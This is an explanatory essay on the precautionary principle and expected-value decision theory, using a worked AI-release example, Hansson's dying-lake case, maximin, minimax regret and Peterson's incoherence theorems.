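# Precaution and expected value: giving up benefits to avoid catastrophic errors, and how this bears on releasing AI systems

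## What expected value recommends, and what it means to trade it for safety

Precaution in public decisions means giving up some benefit now to make a severe harm less likely later. A drug regulator does this when it asks for one more trial, as does a company that holds back an AI system for further testing. German lawmakers wrote the idea into law in the 1970s, when they restricted substances suspected of damaging the environment before the evidence was conclusive. They called this the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or "precautionary principle", and the English phrase now appears in treaties and statutes on the environment, food, health and trade.

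The usual alternative is to choose the option with the best average result, or expected value. The two approaches often agree, since even a small chance of an enormous loss lowers an option's average. They disagree when the safer option has the worse average. The *cost of caution* is the expected value that the decision-maker gives up by choosing the safer option anyway. A *precautionary rule* is a decision rule that gives extra weight to avoiding severe harm, even when that means giving up expected value.

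### Expected value and expected utility

An option's *expected value* is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. A lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing has an expected value of 10,000. Daniel Bernoulli, the eighteenth-century mathematician, observed that a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for this ticket but a pauper could not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains this by the diminishing marginal utility of money, meaning that each further ducat is worth less to a person the more he already has. *Expected utility* is the same weighted average, with each result measured by how good it is for someone.

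The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. In the encyclopedia's example, a walker faces a 60% chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 on average and leaving it gives 4. If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the walker ranks the outcomes the same way, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher average, 4.4 against 4. Similarly, a regulator who knows that a catastrophe is worse than a delay can't compare averages without some idea of how much worse it is.

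### Mistaken approval and mistaken delay

Someone deciding whether to release an AI system can make a *mistaken approval*, releasing a system that turns out to be seriously harmful, or a *mistaken delay*, holding back one that would have been safe and useful.

Statisticians name these errors according to the hypothesis they start from. If that hypothesis is that a substance does no harm, wrongly rejecting it (a type I error) leads to a mistaken delay, and wrongly keeping it (a type II error) leads to a mistaken approval. Scientists ordinarily guard harder against type I errors, because a false finding distorts later research that builds on it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a school of thought that wants regulators to reverse this preference, because falsely believing that a substance is safe can be disastrous. Whether and how far they should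 do so depends on how harmful and how likely each error is.

### A release decision in numbers

Suppose a developer has a system that brings a benefit B = 100 if it is safe and a loss L = 9,900 if it proves catastrophic. Never releasing it yields 0. With a probability p of catastrophe, the expected value of release is

(1 − p) × B − p × L = B − p × (B + L) = 100 − 10,000p.

Setting this to zero gives the *break-even probability*, at which releasing and not releasing have the same expected value:

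p = B / (B + L) = 100 / 10,000 = 1%.

If a catastrophe would do 99 times as much harm as the benefit would do good, releasing the AI system has positive expected value only if a safe outcome is more than 99 times as likely as a catastrophe.

The same formula has long been used in medicine. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, consider a clinician choosing between watching a patient and treating aggressively, with side effects. Their threshold probability of illness is the advantage of watching if the patient is healthy, divided by the sum of that advantage and the advantage of treating if the patient is ill. Releasing the system corresponds to watching and withholding it corresponds to treating, so the fraction is again 100 / (100 + 9,900).

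Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.5%, half the break-even level. Further testing and repair would reduce it to 0.3%, but the delay would lower the value of every outcome by 30.

| Option | Chance of catastrophe | Result if safe | Result if catastrophic | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.5% | 100 | −9,900 | 50 |
| Wait, then release | 0.3% | 70 | −9,930 | 40 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | does not arise | 0 |

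Releasing now has the highest expected value. Waiting reduces the risk of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points, which on these figures is worth 0.002 × 10,000 = 20. The developer gives up 30 in benefits to get that reduction, so the expected value of waiting is 10 lower than that of releasing now.

That does not make waiting a mistake, because the figure of 9,900 may be wrong or the developer may not accept it. What loss would justify the wait? Leaving L open, waiting is at least as good as releasing now when

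0.997 × 100 − 0.003 × L − 30 ≥ 0.995 × 100 − 0.005 × L,

which simplifies to 0.002 × L ≥ 29.8, or L ≥ 14,900. The reasoning is perhaps easier to see over a thousand such systems. Releasing all of them at once brings five catastrophes on average, and waiting brings three. The delays cost 30,000 in total and prevent two catastrophes, so each prevented catastrophe costs 15,000. Preventing one also saves the benefit of 100 that the system would otherwise have failed to deliver, which leaves 14,900 for the loss itself.

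Someone who judges by expected value treats the catastrophe as a loss of at least 14,900 if they wait on these terms, and at most 14,900 if they release now. Their choice implies this even if they never write the number down, and many people would find it distasteful to do so where the loss consists of lives. But stating the number at least lets others check whether the same regulator gives up 15,000 to prevent one disaster and refuses to give up 500 to prevent another just as bad.

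Like the loss, the cost of delay is an estimate. The example treats it as a single sum, but it usually grows with time. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a welfare model of releasing open-weight AI systems (those whose parameters anyone can download), counts a delay cost for each year before release and compares it with the harm expected before and after release. The example also leaves out *option value*, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known.

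### Three grounds for waiting

People who favour waiting in a case like this may have quite different reasons, and the reasons call for different evidence.

The calculation may have undercounted the losses, in which case waiting could have the higher expected value after all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists criticisms that ordinary risk management ignores low probabilities, weighs present costs above future benefits, and leaves out secondary effects such as the social upheaval that follows a disaster. If the true loss in the example is 16,000, releasing now is worth 19.5 and waiting is worth 21.7, so a developer who waits gives up no expected value.

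Diminishing marginal utility can have the same effect. Suppose the people exposed to the loss own 15,000 units in all, and each doubling of what they own is worth the same to them (a logarithmic utility). A catastrophe would leave them with about a third of their wealth. Releasing now is then as good for them as a sure gain of about 18 units, and waiting is as good as a sure gain of about 21. Waiting still gives up 10 units of expected wealth, but it has the higher expected utility. This effect is the basis for the claim that expected utility already includes precaution and needs no further principle, at least where the probabilities are available. The encyclopedia attributes this claim to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, among others.

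A decision-maker may also be averse to risk in a stronger sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) illustrates the difference with two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin toss between two cups and none. One cannot tolerate a second cup, so the chance of two is worth little to her. The other would enjoy the second cup as much as the first, but she wants a guaranteed minimum and would give it up only for a chance at a very large prize. The first drinker's preference comes from how much she values the coffee, while the second's comes from how the possible results are spread, which expected utility does not count separately.

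One family of theories allows for it by letting the weight on a result depend on its rank as well as its probability, so that the worst results can count for more. In the release example, with L still at 9,900, a developer who weights catastrophe at one and a half times its probability values the two options equally, at 25 each. With any heavier weight, he waits. Someone who sees him wait cannot tell whether he thinks the loss is larger than 9,900 or is giving it more weight than its probability warrants.

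Many people show this second kind of caution, though it may not be rational. In a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Yet they also prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No assignment of utilities to the three sums fits both preferences. People seem willing to give up a good deal of expected winnings to remove that last 1%, which is very close to what the cautious developer does. But the article cites a 1988 proof by Peter Hammond that people who depart from expected utility must, over a series of choices, either act inconsistently or stop judging acts by their consequences alone. Critics of expected utility reply that the proof doesn't apply to their own rules, or that its result is tolerable. A regulator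 who justifies caution this way is relying on a contested theory and should probably say so.

The remaining ground is that nobody knows the probabilities. Decision theorists use *risk* for situations where the possible results and their probabilities are both known, as in roulette or car insurance. Under *deep uncertainty*, the possible results are roughly known but nobody can give reliable probabilities. The release example assumed known probabilities. Yet if the present chance of catastrophe is 0.7% instead of 0.5%, releasing now is worth 30, less than the 40 from waiting (still at 0.3%). It is hard to believe that anyone could estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster to within a fifth of a percentage point.

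Some people think that being unsure of the probability p does not change the method. Dominitz and Manski point out that expected welfare in a problem of this form is linear in p. Someone willing to assign probabilities to several values of p can therefore use the mean as if it were the true value. A developer who thinks 0.1% and 0.9% equally likely should act exactly like one who is sure of 0.5%.

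Many people resist that step. Daniel Ellsberg described an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but also on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". In each case, they choose the bet whose chance of winning they know, but no single set of probabilities justifies both preferences. Anyone who thinks these choices are reasonable needs a rule that doesn't rely on a single average, such as *maximin*, which picks the option whose worst possible result is least bad.

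A further difficulty arises when the list of possible results is incomplete. Dominitz and Manski quote the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, who describe a regulator choosing between a well-understood option and one that depends heavily on "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, analyzing only the known risks will make the second option look better than it is. Dominitz and Manski handle this by adding a residual state, "none of the above", with its own weight and limits on how much worse the novel option could be in that state. In the release example, releasing now leads by 10 in the known states. If a surprise would make releasing now at least 1,000 worse than waiting, any weight above 0.01 on the residual state reverses the choice. The argument depends on surprises being worse for one option than the other, and someone who also expects nasty surprises from delay can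 use the same argument against waiting.

### Weak and strong precautionary rules

The best-known official statements of precaution differ in how much they require. Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty shall ..." for putting off cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This is a weak form of precaution because it rules out one excuse for doing nothing but still allows costs to be weighed. A believer in expected value can accept it, since she already counts a harm with a probability of 0.5%, whether or not anyone has proved it. She could add that if the loss is 9,900, a delay that costs 30 and is worth 20 is not cost-effective.

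Sunstein regards such weak forms as trivial because everyone already complies with them. The history of regulation makes that doubtful. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that opponents of regulation have in many cases argued against acting because there was no conclusive proof, and asbestos is an example of what can happen when authorities wait for it.

The strong form comes from a meeting of scientists, lawyers and activists at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Their statement, in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), says that when an activity threatens health or the environment, "precautionary measures should be taken" even if science has not fully established cause and effect. It also says that the proponent of the activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". The participants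 complained that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products the benefit of the doubt.

How much expected value the rule gives up depends on the standard of proof. If the developer in the example must show that the chance of catastrophe is below 1%, the rule's threshold matches the break-even probability, and the rule gives up no expected value, provided that the evidence is good enough to show it. If the developer must show that the chance is below 0.3%, the rule requires the wait or something stricter. If the developer must show that it is zero, no system can ever be released. Defenders of the strong form usually have some threshold short of certainty in mind, but the Wingspread wording does not specify one.

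Sunstein's main objection to strong precaution is that it forbids everything. If any possible risk to health or safety triggers regulation, then regulation must itself be prohibited, because it carries risks too. Others reply that serious versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers, and that the dangers of acting and of refraining are seldom equal. This seems to answer the objection, but it requires someone to compare the two sets of dangers.

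### The harm that waiting does

The case for expected value is strongest in that comparison. In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, Tomasik argues against the popular version of precaution, which assumes the worst about a substance until research proves otherwise. He imagines two new pesticides, each with one preliminary study behind it. The first looks very likely to cause cancer, and the second shows no sign of it. Neither result is certain, so regulators following the rule would treat both as serious carcinogens and spend as much effort controlling one as the other. Tomasik would rather give rough probabilities of 0.9 that the first is carcinogenic and 0.4 that the second is than assign both a probability of 1.

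His other example concerns paper mills. Bleaching with chlorine produces dioxin, which the US Environmental Protection Agency described in 1985 as the most potent carcinogen ever tested in laboratory animals. Safe alternatives exist, but suppose they did not, and a chemist found a new bleach, equally cheap and effective, whose by-products nobody had studied. They might be as bad as dioxin, but probably are not. Someone who assumes the worst has no reason to switch, so the mills keep releasing dioxin during the years of study, and people fall ill because of the caution. Likewise, if the units in the release example are lives, the 30 lost to the delay are people the system would have saved.

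This objection counts harm from delay as much as harm from release. That is hard to fault in principle, but it assumes that decision-makers estimate both harms with equal care, and the philosopher Daniel Steel has argued from the historical record that they do not. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steel found that long delays in responding to emerging threats had often led to serious and lasting damage. In supposed cases of excessive precaution, he found that often no regulation had followed, and most of the rules that did follow were mild and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. He concludes that a precautionary principle is needed to correct a systematic bias. The evidence is suggestive, though a record of this kind captures injuries better than benefits that never arrived.

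Tomasik does not think that expected value always favours speed. Both of his examples replace a known hazard with something similar in kind. For a fundamentally new technology, such as molecular nanotechnology, the same calculation leads him to recommend a high degree of caution. If nanotechnology works, people can have it for billions of years, so a delay gives up only a tiny part of the benefit. If it goes wrong, it could cause social dislocation and increase suffering, in the worst cases indefinitely. In the terms of the release example, the loss is vast and delay gives up little by comparison, so even a small reduction in risk is worth a long wait. But he warns that if careful developers wait too long, less scrupulous ones may overtake them, and the careful developers may then lack the safety measures they need. He would rather address that danger through coordinated controls, similar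 to arms control, than through a race.

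## A dying lake: choosing when nobody knows the odds

In the release example, the developer could estimate the probability of catastrophe. Often nobody can, and the decision then depends heavily on which rule the decision-maker follows. *The Limits of Precaution* (Hansson, 1997) describes a lake that is dying for reasons scientists do not fully understand. The authorities can add a large amount of iron acetate to the water or do nothing. Some scientists think the iron will save the lake, which will otherwise die. Others think the lake will recover with or without the iron, and a third group thinks it will die either way. They all agree that the iron will harm land animals that drink the water, though this is less serious than losing the lake.

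The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which retells the case, counts the death of the lake as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5. (Its table prints the first result below as 5, but the regrets it calculates require −5.)

| Option | If the iron works | If the lake recovers anyway | If the lake is doomed | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
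| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

Maximin compares only the worst result of each option. If the authority adds the iron, the worst result is that the lake dies anyway and the animals suffer too (−17). If it does nothing, the worst result is a dead lake (−12), so an authority that follows maximin leaves the lake alone. It doesn't need the exact figures, because a dead lake with sick animals around it is clearly worse than a dead lake alone.

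*Minimax regret* picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret is the gap between its result and the best result the authority could have had if it had known which scientists were right. Doing nothing has a regret of 7 if the iron works, and adding the iron has a regret of 5 if the lake recovers or dies regardless, so the authority adds the iron. The choice does depend on the figures here. If the harm to the animals were 7, the largest regret would be 7 for adding the iron and 5 for doing nothing, and the authority would do nothing.

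To decide by expected value, an authority needs a probability that the iron works. Adding iron is 7 better than doing nothing if it works and 5 worse if it doesn't. By the same reasoning as for releasing an AI system, the break-even probability is 5 / (5 + 7) = 5/12, or about 42%. It doesn't matter how the remaining probability is split between recovery and doom, because adding iron loses 5 in both cases.

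### A range of probabilities

The authority may know too little to settle on one probability but enough to rule some out. In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for this situation called *maxmin expected utility*. The decision-maker works out each option's average under every set of probabilities she takes seriously, then picks the option whose lowest average is highest.

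Suppose everyone puts the chance that the lake is doomed at 0.2, but estimates of the chance that the iron works run from 0.2 to 0.6. Adding the iron has the same average throughout, because the result is −5 whether the iron works or the lake recovers anyway:

0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × (−17) = −7.4.

Doing nothing has its lowest average when the iron is most likely to work:

0.6 × (−12) + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × (−12) = −9.6.

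So the authority adds the iron. If it had used the midpoint, 0.4, as its single estimate, doing nothing would have averaged −7.2, and the authority would have left the lake alone.

The rule also fits how most people bet on Ellsberg's urn. The chance of drawing red is exactly one third, while the chance of drawing black could be anything from zero to two thirds, so a person who judges each bet by its lowest possible average payoff prefers red. The same person prefers "black or yellow", which has a two-thirds chance of winning, to "red or yellow", which might have only a one-third chance.

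However, her decisions depend on where the range ends. The authority adds the iron even when its estimates run only from 0.38 to 0.42, because the top of that range is just above 5/12. If it widens the range until no probability is ruled out, the lowest averages become the worst results, −17 for adding iron and −12 for doing nothing. It is then following maximin, so it does nothing. As its uncertainty grows, the authority therefore switches from doing nothing to adding iron, and then back to doing nothing.

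An authority that knows the probabilities may still want to be cautious. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, defends a rule of the rank-dependent kind, which gives extra weight to worse results without ignoring the better ones. In one of her illustrations, a cautious person squares the probability of doing better than the worst result. Suppose that the iron has a 0.4 chance of working, and that the lake has a 0.4 chance of recovering anyway and a 0.2 chance of being doomed. Adding the iron guarantees at least −17 and has a 0.8 chance of doing 12 better, which counts as 0.64:

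−17 + 0.64 × 12 = −9.32.

Doing nothing guarantees at least −12 and has a 0.4 chance of doing 12 better, which counts as 0.16:

−12 + 0.16 × 12 = −10.08.

This authority adds the iron, even though doing nothing has a slightly higher expected value. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that this kind of risk avoidance is a better foundation for precaution than a dislike of unknown probabilities.

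An official who calls for "caution" at the lake has therefore not yet said whether to add the iron. The word covers several rules that lead to different decisions. Sandin, Peterson and colleagues argue in *Five charges against the precautionary principle* that the principle is no vaguer than other decision principles and that people can make it precise through elaboration and practice. That seems right, but whoever makes it precise has to choose between the rules.

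### Hansson against Chisholm and Clarke

Hansson would choose maximin. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks precaution means avoiding bad outcomes, especially the worst, so the precautionary choice is to keep the iron out of the lake. Four years earlier, in *Natural resource management and the Precautionary Principle*, the economists Chisholm and Clarke (1993) had preferred minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. Minimax regret can also justify a precautionary measure when nobody knows whether it will work, if the damage without it could be large enough.

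Clarke (2008) restates their model in *Classical decision rules and adaptation to climate change*. A catastrophe would cause a loss of L and a measure against it a loss of C, and nobody knows whether the catastrophe will come or whether the measure would prevent it. If the measure fails, society loses both L and C, which is worse than losing L alone, so maximin rules out the measure however small C is. At the lake, even if the iron did only 0.01 of harm to the animals, adding it could still lead to −12.01, and the authority would withhold it. Clarke objects that a policymaker who followed this rule could never take an action that might fail to avert a disaster.

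Under minimax regret, the authority takes the measure if L − C is greater than C, that is, if L > 2C. At the lake, L is 12 and C is 5, so the condition is narrowly met and the authority adds the iron. Clarke regards this as a sensible way to think about insurance when probabilities are missing, since one buys cover if it is cheap compared with the possible loss. Someone who went by expected value and gave the measure an even chance of averting a catastrophe would make the same choice. But the rule ignores evidence that the chance is lower, so the authority would add the iron even if only one scientist in a hundred thought it would work.

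Under minimax regret, adding an option nobody would choose can also change the decision. Suppose someone suggests stocking the lake with a new fish, which would bring a gain of 3 if the lake recovers by itself and a loss of 20 otherwise. The authority rejects the idea because it could lead to a regret of 15. But the fish raises the best available result if the lake recovers, so adding the iron now falls 8 short of that result instead of 5. The largest regret from the iron is now 8, against 7 from doing nothing, so the authority leaves the lake alone.

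Clarke found another weakness in minimax regret. He and Chisholm had recommended measures that do some good even if they fail in their main purpose. If the side benefit arrives whatever happens, it offsets some of the measure's harm and strengthens the case for acting. If it arrives only in some circumstances, it may not affect the choice under minimax regret. Suppose a treatment for the lake does slightly more harm than iron acetate, 5.1 instead of 5, but brings a benefit of 4 if the lake recovers anyway. Its largest regret is 5.1, which occurs if the lake is doomed, so the authority prefers the iron. By expected value, the new treatment is better than the iron if the lake has more than a 2.5% chance of recovering by itself.

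Maximin is just as sensitive to which views are on the list. If the authority dismisses the view that the lake is doomed, the worst results become −5 with the iron and −12 without it, so under maximin it adds the iron after all. Hansson acknowledges this limit of precaution. Decision-makers have to exclude far-fetched scenarios, and he thinks it is difficult to find a principled cutoff. He also warns that local caution can add up to recklessness overall. For instance, ten farmers who each drain their fields to avoid their own worst flood may together flood the town downstream.

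This dispute is partly about what "precaution" means. Hansson may well be right that it ordinarily means avoiding the worst outcome, but that does not make maximin a good guide at this lake. Maximin protects only the animals, and only if the lake is lost anyway, and it requires the authority to give up any chance of rescuing the lake.

### When maximin is reasonable

Maximin became prominent in moral philosophy through John Rawls. In his theory of justice, people choose principles for their society without knowing what place they will have in it, and Rawls assumes that they would use maximin. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, the economist Harsanyi (1975) objected that the rule leads to absurd decisions. He thought that people in that position should maximize expected utility, assuming they are equally likely to turn out to be anyone in the society.

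It is easy to find cases where maximin gives absurd results. Suppose the iron has a 99% chance of working and the lake has a 1% chance of being doomed. Adding the iron then averages −5.12 and doing nothing averages −12, but an authority that follows maximin still does nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another example, in which one option yields 7 or 6 and the other yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, even if the higher result in each pair has a 99% chance and the averages are therefore 6.99 and 14.90.

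Defenders of maximin usually reply by restricting it. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), draws on Rawls for four conditions under which the rule makes sense:

- The decision-makers cannot know how likely the outcomes are, or can estimate it only very insecurely.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
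- The outcomes they consider are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

These conditions exclude the absurd cases. If the iron is known to have a 99% chance of working, the condition that the odds be unknown isn't met. In the choice between 7 or 6 and 15 or 5, a gain of 8 matters and 5 is acceptable. But suppose the numbers are sacks of grain, a family needs six to survive the winter, and nobody can guess the odds. Then it seems quite sensible to choose the option that yields at least 6. The economist Jonathan Aldred similarly interprets the condition about gains as covering outcomes so bad that no possible gain could outweigh them.

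Hansson's lake does not meet the conditions either. Nobody knows the likelihoods, and every opinion has scientists behind it, but the minimum that maximin guarantees is a dead lake. The gain above that minimum is a living lake, which the authority cares about most. Gardiner can therefore accept maximin as the right form of precaution in some cases without following Hansson in this one. His everyday example of a case that fits is buying insurance. He thinks the dispute over climate change is about whether the conditions hold, for instance which outcomes are unacceptable, and not about whether the rule is right when they do.

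The philosopher Greg Bognar argues that the restricted rule is redundant, because wherever it applies, people would reach the same decisions by treating the outcomes as equally likely and maximizing expected utility, a method that also works elsewhere. However, the result of that method depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. If each of the three opinions about the lake has a probability of one third, adding the iron averages −9 and doing nothing −8, so the authority does nothing. But two of the opinions agree that the iron makes no difference to the lake. Someone who starts by asking whether the iron will make a difference, and gives each answer a probability of one half, will add it. Hansson uses the term "tuxedo fallacy" for treating real uncertainty as if it came with a casino's known odds.

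People who share Harsanyi's confidence in equal probabilities will probably not accept this. They can say that any decision implies some view of the odds, and that it is better to state that view than to pretend to have none. If so, Gardiner's condition about unknown likelihoods is hardly ever met, and maximin has almost no use. Whether maximin is useful depends largely on whether a person can know so little that even a rough probability would be misleading.

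Gardiner's demand for realistic outcomes raises a related difficulty. Hopster notes that several philosophers impose a similar condition, under names such as the "anti-paranoia requirement", so that nobody has to take precautions against every imaginable catastrophe. But calling an outcome realistic seems to give it some minimum probability, which the decision-makers supposedly cannot do. The philosopher David Resnik replies that plausibility is different from probability, because scientists can judge whether a hypothesis is coherent, has precedents and explains the evidence without saying how likely it is. This helps with far-fetched hypotheses, but it helps less when respectable scientists disagree, as they do about the lake.

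Others doubt that Gardiner has found the core of precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that several practices from navigation together fit people's intuitions about precaution better than his principle does, and that nobody can rank these practices by strength.

### Whether precaution forbids every option

Sunstein (2003) objects in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that strong precaution forbids every option, and this does seem true at the lake. Adding the iron may poison animals for nothing, and leaving the lake alone may let it die, so an authority that must avoid any step that risks environmental harm can do neither.

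Sunstein's objection applies to principles that test each option separately against a fixed standard. It does not apply to maximin or minimax regret, which compare the options with each other and so always permit at least one. Limiting the principles he criticizes to severe dangers, as defenders suggest, can help. Suppose only harms above 10 count, and the authority considers only what its own choice could bring about. It is then allowed to add the iron but forbidden to leave a lake to die that it could have saved. If the iron did 11 of harm, both options would again be forbidden.

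The economist Alan Randall, who defends precaution, accepts part of the objection. He agrees that a precaution against one harm should not raise the overall level of threat, and sees no reason why a precautionary principle could not account for this. But the people at the lake disagree about which choice poses the greater threat. The iron does if they judge it by its worst result, but doing nothing is the greater threat if they consider what the authority might fail to save.

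Regulators often avoid the paralysis by deciding in advance who must prove what. Sachs (2011) defends the strong principle with the example of chemicals regulation in the United States, arguing that the principle can give practical guidance for strengthening a weak regime. A rule that keeps a new chemical off the market until its maker has shown it to be safe is clear enough to follow. Sunstein could answer that the rule is clear only because it ignores the harm people suffer by going without the chemical, as in Tomasik's example of the untested bleach.

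Sunstein accepts some kinds of precaution and has proposed a narrower principle for catastrophic harms. Martin Peterson's criticism goes further. He had defended the precautionary principle with Sandin and Hansson, but in 2006 he claimed to prove that no serious version of it is consistent with reasonable conditions on rational choice. His proof assumes that decision-makers can at least rank outcomes by likelihood, so it does not rely on the total ignorance that makes the lake decision so difficult.

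## Ranking options by their chance of catastrophe: is the rule coherent?

Someone who can tell which of two options is less likely to end in catastrophe could follow the simple precautionary rule of always choosing that option. In the release example, the developer would never release the system, because only withholding it carries no chance of catastrophe. He would give up an expected value of 50, and would have to withhold the system even if the benefit were a thousand times larger.

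Many people would object that this rule gives up too much benefit. In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, Peterson (2006) goes further and claims that no version of the precautionary principle can reasonably guide decisions that may lead to "fatal" outcomes, by which he means catastrophes. "Incoherent" is perhaps too strong, since the rule conflicts with other conditions on rational choice but does not contradict itself. Peterson's objection matters only if a defender of precaution has reason to accept those conditions.

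### Where catastrophe begins

Anyone who follows the rule has to separate catastrophes from other bad results. Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* illustrates how difficult this is with a train accident in Kaprun, Austria, that killed 155 people. The country observed two days of mourning, and the regional governor called the accident a catastrophe. In 2010, 552 people died on Austria's roads, and few people would call those deaths a catastrophe.

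Peterson defines a catastrophe as an outcome whose utility is at or below some threshold. Whether road deaths are a catastrophe then depends on how one groups them into outcomes. If a government raises the speed limit and 155 more people die over four months, their deaths look like a single outcome of the policy, and that outcome may be a catastrophe. If the same number die in unrelated accidents, each death is a separate outcome, and none of them is a catastrophe.

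The decision analyst Ralph Keeney compared risks instead of outcomes. If two risks have the same expected number of deaths, he counts the one that could kill more people as more catastrophic. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is therefore more catastrophic than one certain death. Keeney's definition fits the difference between trains and roads, but it requires precise probabilities, which Stefánsson thinks we lack for artificial intelligence and geoengineering. The judge Richard Posner defines a catastrophe as a harm so great and sudden that it seems "discontinuous with the flow of events that preceded it". Kaprun probably meets this definition, though applying it depends heavily on the observer's judgment.

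Peterson's theorems require only a cut-off, which he allows to be vague. In the release example, a loss of 9,900 is clearly beyond the cut-off and a loss of 30 from delay is not.

### Options with the same chance of catastrophe

Peterson's first version of the rule has two parts. If one option is more likely than another to lead to a fatal outcome, the decision-maker should prefer the other. If both are equally likely to do so, she should count them as equally good. He combines this with three conditions on rational preference:

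- *Total order*: she can compare any two options, and her preferences are transitive, so that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- *Dominance*: if one option turns out at least as well as another in every possible state of the world, she does not prefer the other.
- *Covariance*: other things being equal, the less likely a bad outcome is, the better.

The rule's treatment of ties conflicts with covariance. Suppose a developer can build two versions of a system, each with a 0.5% chance of catastrophe. The first has a 60% chance of a benefit of 20 and a 39.5% chance of a benefit of 100. The second has a 39.5% chance of a benefit of 20 and a 60% chance of a benefit of 100. By covariance, the second version is better, because the larger benefit is more likely and the smaller one less likely. But both versions have the same chance of catastrophe, so the rule ranks them as equally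 good.

Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, proves that covariance alone leads to a contradiction, without total order or dominance. His proof swaps two outcomes that are both fatal. For example, two systems might have the same overall chance of catastrophe, but if they went wrong, the first would probably kill a million people and the second a thousand. The developer would also have to be indifferent between these systems, which is even harder to accept.

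A defender of precaution can avoid the problem by dropping the part about ties. She would compare the options' chances of catastrophe and use expected utility only to choose between options with the same chance. Paul Bartha and his co-authors have developed a theory of this kind, in which avoiding catastrophe always comes first. But a benefit can then only break a tie, so a developer would have to choose a system with a 0.3% chance of catastrophe and a benefit of 1 over a system with a 0.3001% chance and a benefit of a million. Most defenders of precaution do not want a rule this absolute, so they need one that allows trade-offs.

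### Small increases that add up

Peterson's second theorem concerns a weaker rule, which has no clause about ties. It requires the decision-maker to prefer the option less likely to lead to a fatal outcome only when three conditions hold: the fatal outcomes are equally bad, neither is so unlikely that it can be ignored, and one is "sufficiently" more likely than the other. Peterson thought no advocate of precaution could reasonably reject a rule this weak.

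He combines it with a continuity condition he calls Archimedean. Under this condition, if a mediocre result becomes more likely at the expense of a better one, some reduction in the chance of a fatal result will exactly make up for it. Boyer-Kassem (2017) illustrates this in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* with a gamble that has equal chances of +10, +5, −5 and −10, where −10 can stand for the fatal result. Moving ten percentage points of probability from +10 to +5 lowers the average by 0.5, and moving ten points from −10 to −5 raises it by the same amount.

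Peterson proved that the weaker rule, this condition, total order and dominance cannot all hold. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) reached a contradiction without assuming dominance and with a weaker form of continuity. His argument works by small steps. Suppose that "sufficiently" more likely means at least 0.2 percentage points more likely.

1. A developer has a system with a 0.3% chance of catastrophe.
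2. A second version has a 0.4% chance, but it is also more likely to bring an excellent result, which at least makes up for the added risk. The developer considers it at least as good as the first.
3. A third version has a 0.5% chance and a still higher chance of an excellent result. The developer considers it at least as good as the second.
4. By transitivity, the third version is at least as good as the first.
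5. But the third is 0.2 points more likely than the first to end in catastrophe, so under the rule the developer must prefer the first.

A larger "sufficient" difference would only require more steps. Giving up transitivity is an unattractive solution, because someone with circular preferences may pay to exchange each option for the next and end up with her original option and less money.

Daniel Steel objected to the exact balancing in Peterson's condition. If people can describe evidence only as "strong" or "minimal" and results only as "good" or "excellent", they can't say which increase in one precisely offsets a change in the other. Stefánsson's proof avoids this objection because it requires only a large enough gain, not an exact offset. He thinks defenders of precaution should accept at least this weaker condition. He wrote that most people happily endorse AI research, even though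 it plausibly makes a catastrophe more likely, because they expect benefits such as fewer traffic deaths and more accurate diagnoses.

### Unknown odds and incomparable values

Boyer-Kassem thinks that Peterson's theorem leaves out the cases where precaution matters most. One of his examples is the unexpected damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer. People can hardly compare how likely the possible outcomes are if they cannot list them.

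Boyer-Kassem's other main objection concerns values. Peterson himself describes precaution as the view that some outcomes are so bad that people should avoid them even if the potential benefit is enormous. Boyer-Kassem replies that someone who holds this view has already rejected the continuity condition. He also doubts that it is fair to measure an economic gain in one place and a loss of lives in another on a common scale.

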